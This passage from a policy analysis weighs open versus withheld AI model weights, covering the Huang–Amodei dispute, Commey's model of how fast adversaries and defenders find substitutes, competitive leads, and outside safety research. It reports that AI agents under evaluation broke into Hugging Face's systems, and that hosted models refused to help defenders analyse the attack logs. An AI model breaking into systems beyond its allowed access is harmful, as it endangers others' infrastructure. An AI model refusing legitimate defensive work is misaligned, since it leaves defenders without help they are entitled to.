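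Google and OpenAI first abstained but later signed, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Anthropic was then the only frontier laboratory that had declined to sign, and Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) described it as alone in defending a business model that all three companies rely on.

Amodei replied on 27 July, in a statement on Anthropic's website, that the company had never sought a ban on open-weight models and that a ban would not stop bad actors, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He wanted mandatory safety tests before release for both open and closed models, tighter controls on chip exports, and action against large-scale distillation.

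Huang and Amodei therefore disagree less about policy than their fight suggested. Their main factual disagreement is about whether attackers or defenders gain more from wide access to a powerful model. The signatories say defenders do. Amodei thinks it at least as likely that attackers do, and his strongest example is biology. A capable model might help somebody quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years.

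Both men also have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to the many organisations that run open models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, points out that a company that profits from restricted access may withhold more than is good for society, while a company that gains from wide adoption may release too much if other people are harmed by misuse.

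An incident in the same month gave the signatories' position some support. AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's staff asked hosted commercial models to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack, but the models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the work with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that they ran themselves. The attack came mainly from an internal OpenAI research model that had never been released to the public, so withholding a model does not remove the danger from its use inside the company. Commey cautions that one case cannot show how often hosted models obstruct defenders, or that publishing weights would have prevented the attack.

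### Who has to wait

Commey's paper is an attempt to make the disagreement about attackers and defenders precise. People who cannot get a withheld model look for a substitute. They may steal the weights, distil the hosted version, buy access through an intermediary or wait for a rival's release. Commey assumes that each group finds a substitute at a constant rate of λ per year. The average wait is then 1/λ years, and the chance of still having no substitute after *t* years is

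e^(−λ*t*).

The baseline rates are 0.95 for skilled adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, and 0.70 for defenders, many of whom are small organisations with fewer ways to get around the restriction.

| | Skilled adversaries | Defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Rate per year (assumed) | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Average wait | 1.05 years | 1.43 years |
| Still without a substitute after 6 months | 62% | 70% |
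| Still without a substitute after 1 year | 39% | 50% |

Publishing the weights helps only those who would otherwise still lack access. At six months that is 62 per cent of the adversaries and 70 per cent of the defenders, so if the model is equally useful to both, publication adds slightly more to the defenders' capability. Withholding the weights leaves a larger share of adversaries than defenders with access.

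Nobody has measured how fast adversaries or defenders find substitutes, and Commey calls the values used for these rates illustrative assumptions. The result reverses if defenders find substitutes faster than adversaries. At rates of 0.2 a year for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, 82 per cent of adversaries but only 22 per cent of defenders would still lack a substitute after a year, so publication would mainly help adversaries.

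The evidence on hacking suggests that both baseline rates are too low for anyone who can run a large open-weight model, since those models have recently trailed closed ones by only four to seven months. An open-weight release also reaches adversaries and defenders on the same day, but their searches are independent in the model. If most people get their substitute from such releases, the adversaries' advantage shrinks to what they gain from theft, fraud and faster deployment.

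Opportunists, who lack the skill or money to find a substitute, matter as much as the two groups in the table. Withholding a model keeps it from nearly all of them, while publishing it gives them nearly its full benefit. In an invented example, a model would prevent harm worth 10 if all defenders had it and cause harm worth 8 if all skilled adversaries had it. If opportunists would cause harm worth 1, publication prevents 0.70 × 10 = 7 after six months and causes 0.62 × 8 + 1 ≈ 6, so publishing is better. If they would cause harm worth 3, the total harm rises to about 8 and withholding is better. This example leaves out the lasting harm from published weights that nobody can recall, which also favours withholding.

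Commey's full model includes that cost and gives each of four policies a welfare score. Commey then ran the model on 2,048 combinations of values for 13 of its inputs and recorded which policy scored highest.

| Policy | Score at baseline | Share of combinations in which it was best |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled access only, with no release of weights | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Access for selected defenders, then open weights with safeguards | −1.067 | 31.3% |
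| Open weights with safeguards at once | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions at once | −1.955 | 6.8% |

Some period of withholding was best in about half of the combinations, though it was usually temporary. Permanent withholding did best when misuse by opportunists was severe and skilled adversaries were slow to find substitutes. It was best in 2.5 per cent of the combinations in the lowest quarter of the range for misuse and in 38.2 per cent of those in the highest. These shares depend on the ranges Commey chose, so they are not probabilities. With wider ranges, permanent withholding was best in 32.3 per cent of combinations, and with narrower ones in 7.7 per cent.

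The safeguards in this comparison deter only casual users, on the assumption that skilled users can remove them. This assumption seems realistic. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in *MIT Technology Review*, researchers have found it surprisingly easy to retrain a safe open model to obey harmful requests, and a recent preprint found no method that withstands every kind of tampering.

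A head start for selected defenders works only if they put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy protection at a rate μ and the head start lasts τ years, the chance of this is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)),

where λ is the adversaries' rate. Commey's baseline for μ is 2.5, an average of about five months to deploy. With λ at 0.95, a head start of five months, as in the case of Mythos Preview, would succeed about 55 per cent of the time, and one of a year about 70 per cent. If defenders take two years on average and adversaries three months, a one-year head start succeeds only 11 per cent of the time, and no extension would raise that above 1 in 9.

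The best candidates for withholding are therefore models that would help many unskilled people do serious harm and that few others can match. A model that gives useful help with biological weapons could qualify, because defences take so long to develop that access would do little for defenders. The case is weaker for a model that finds software flaws, since defenders can use it to repair them and an open-weight equivalent is likely within months. Even then, a delay of a few months is useful if defenders take advantage of it. Governments could learn how useful by recording how soon owners fix the flaws that early access reveals. The White House set up a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle in July to pass such findings to defenders, but its announcement gave no figures on repairs.

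### A longer lead for the leading developer

Bostrom's main objection to openness was that it would intensify competition. If all developers have the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, and more of them stay close to the frontier. In a tight race, a leader that paused for, say, six months to design and test a way of controlling a finished system would lose its lead to a less careful developer. The leader might also have to reject a safety measure that makes its system slower. Having more competitors also makes it more likely that at least one will go ahead without safeguards.

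In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of the leading companies also said that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. Competition has not prevented every pause. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the break-in at Hugging Face had forced his company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic chose its six-week delay even though Amodei put the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, in a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026).

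The sharing model behind the delay estimates can also be used to estimate roughly how large a lead secrecy can create. In one example, a leader does 40 per cent of all research and a rival does 10 per cent, the research elasticity is 0.5, and half of all progress comes from methods. If each hides everything, the leader gains about 1.9 months on the rival every year. If half of all ideas get out anyway, it gains about 0.6 months. Even with perfect secrecy, the leader would need more than three years to build up the six-month lead in Bostrom's example. Between two laboratories of equal size, secrecy would give neither a lead. Google took six weeks to match a Claude model in autumn 2026, which suggests that leads among the largest companies are short.

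Secrecy holds back developers far behind the frontier more than those close to it, but the ones far behind are the least able to take the lead. Amodei's proposals for staying ahead of China focus on other measures. He considers export controls on chips the most efficient, since China cannot make enough chips of its own, and he wants to stop distillation because it lets Chinese companies build better models than their chips would otherwise allow. Protecting weights from theft also matters more than withholding papers, because a thief who copies the leading model's weights removes its developer's lead in one step.

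A lead helps safety only if the leader uses it for safety work. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to alignment and similar projects during the delay. Nothing obliges another leader to do the same, and secrecy benefits whoever is ahead, whether or not they are careful. A leader also pushes its rivals to move faster. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) acknowledges that being ahead gives Anthropic more influence over how rivals behave but also "accelerates the field".

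Bostrom also saw a risk that a long lead could let a small group gain control of very powerful AI. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute told *MIT Technology Review* that preventing such a concentration of power is the clearest argument for open models. In a passage that CSET quotes, Yann LeCun rates the short-term dangers of proprietary AI above any catastrophe from the misuse of open systems. Openness might also reduce competitive pressure. Bostrom suggests that developers who expect to share in the benefits of AI even if they lose the race have less reason to put speed before safety.

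He also thought that the timing of openness mattered. Ideas that developers publish long before AI becomes dangerous will have spread widely by then, so publishing them does little to reduce the final lead. Developers could therefore publish openly at first and keep their work secret later. There is now much less time for that open phase because, according to the employees' statement, the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research.

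### Outside safety research

Closed models also hamper people outside the companies who want to make AI safer. Bostrom at first saw no net effect on safety, because outsiders who cannot study a model cannot make it more capable either. But he thought safety work might lose more, for two reasons. Developers can easily fool themselves about the safety of their own systems, since they get less objective feedback on safety than on capability, and outsiders can correct them. Outsiders may also care more about safety because it benefits everyone and earns them no profit. He added that the second reason works the other way for a developer unusually devoted to safety, because outside contributors would dilute that devotion.

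Nobody seems to have measured how much alignment and interpretability research depends on open weights. The closest evidence comes from the CSET study, in which 27 per cent of the open-weight papers examined the inside of a model, but many of those were not about safety. Interpretability is the study of a model's internal workings, so it needs the weights or equivalent access. Much alignment research, such as testing whether a model deceives its users, needs only a hosted version that stays the same throughout the experiment.

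Whether older or weaker open-weight models are good enough depends on the research question. GPT-2 was good enough for developing new methods, but researchers cannot use a weak model to study a failure that only strong ones have. In his September essay, Amodei compared studying the alignment of 2023's models to learning human psychology from bacteria, because those models could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He called current models an almost endless source of insight. If he is right, outside researchers need models near the frontier, and much of what they lose comes from the three to nine months by which open models lag closed ones. That loss is bearable while companies keep releasing strong open-weight models, but it would be far greater if every company kept its weights secret.

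Developers can reduce the loss by publishing their safety methods and keeping the rest private. Bostrom judged openness about safety techniques and risks clearly good, provided it does not reveal too much else. According to Fortune (2025), Amodei similarly regards Anthropic's safety research as a public good. Safety methods are hard to separate from the rest in practice, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment showed.

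Another remedy is gated access, which gives approved outsiders more access than ordinary customers get. Anthropic's embedded evaluators are the most developed example. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess both the training process and the finished model. This restores some of the scrutiny that secrecy removes, but it does little for a university group with its own research idea, because the evaluators are few and work on questions about the company's conduct.

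Controlled access for researchers in general could work well or badly depending on its terms. The history of DuPont's mice suggests that light restrictions matter a great deal and that newcomers gain most from them, so a process that favours established laboratories would leave out the people it could help most. Researchers would also need to be free to publish embarrassing results.

Sending approved researchers a copy of the weights is risky, as the LLaMA leak showed. It would be safer to let them run experiments on the developer's computers without being able to copy the weights. This would also let the developer watch their work. Nobody appears to have tested whether research done this way is as productive as research on downloaded weights.

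Staged release, which many experts favour according to *MIT Technology Review*, offers outsiders more. A model starts closed, and its developer widens access as evidence of its safety accumulates. Commey's reasoning suggests that a natural time to publish the model is when an open-weight model of similar ability already exists. Publishing the older model then gives attackers little that they cannot already get, while researchers who study that particular model gain access they could not get elsewhere. The developer would still reveal part of its design to competitors, so it would have a commercial reason to refuse even when the risk of misuse had largely passed.
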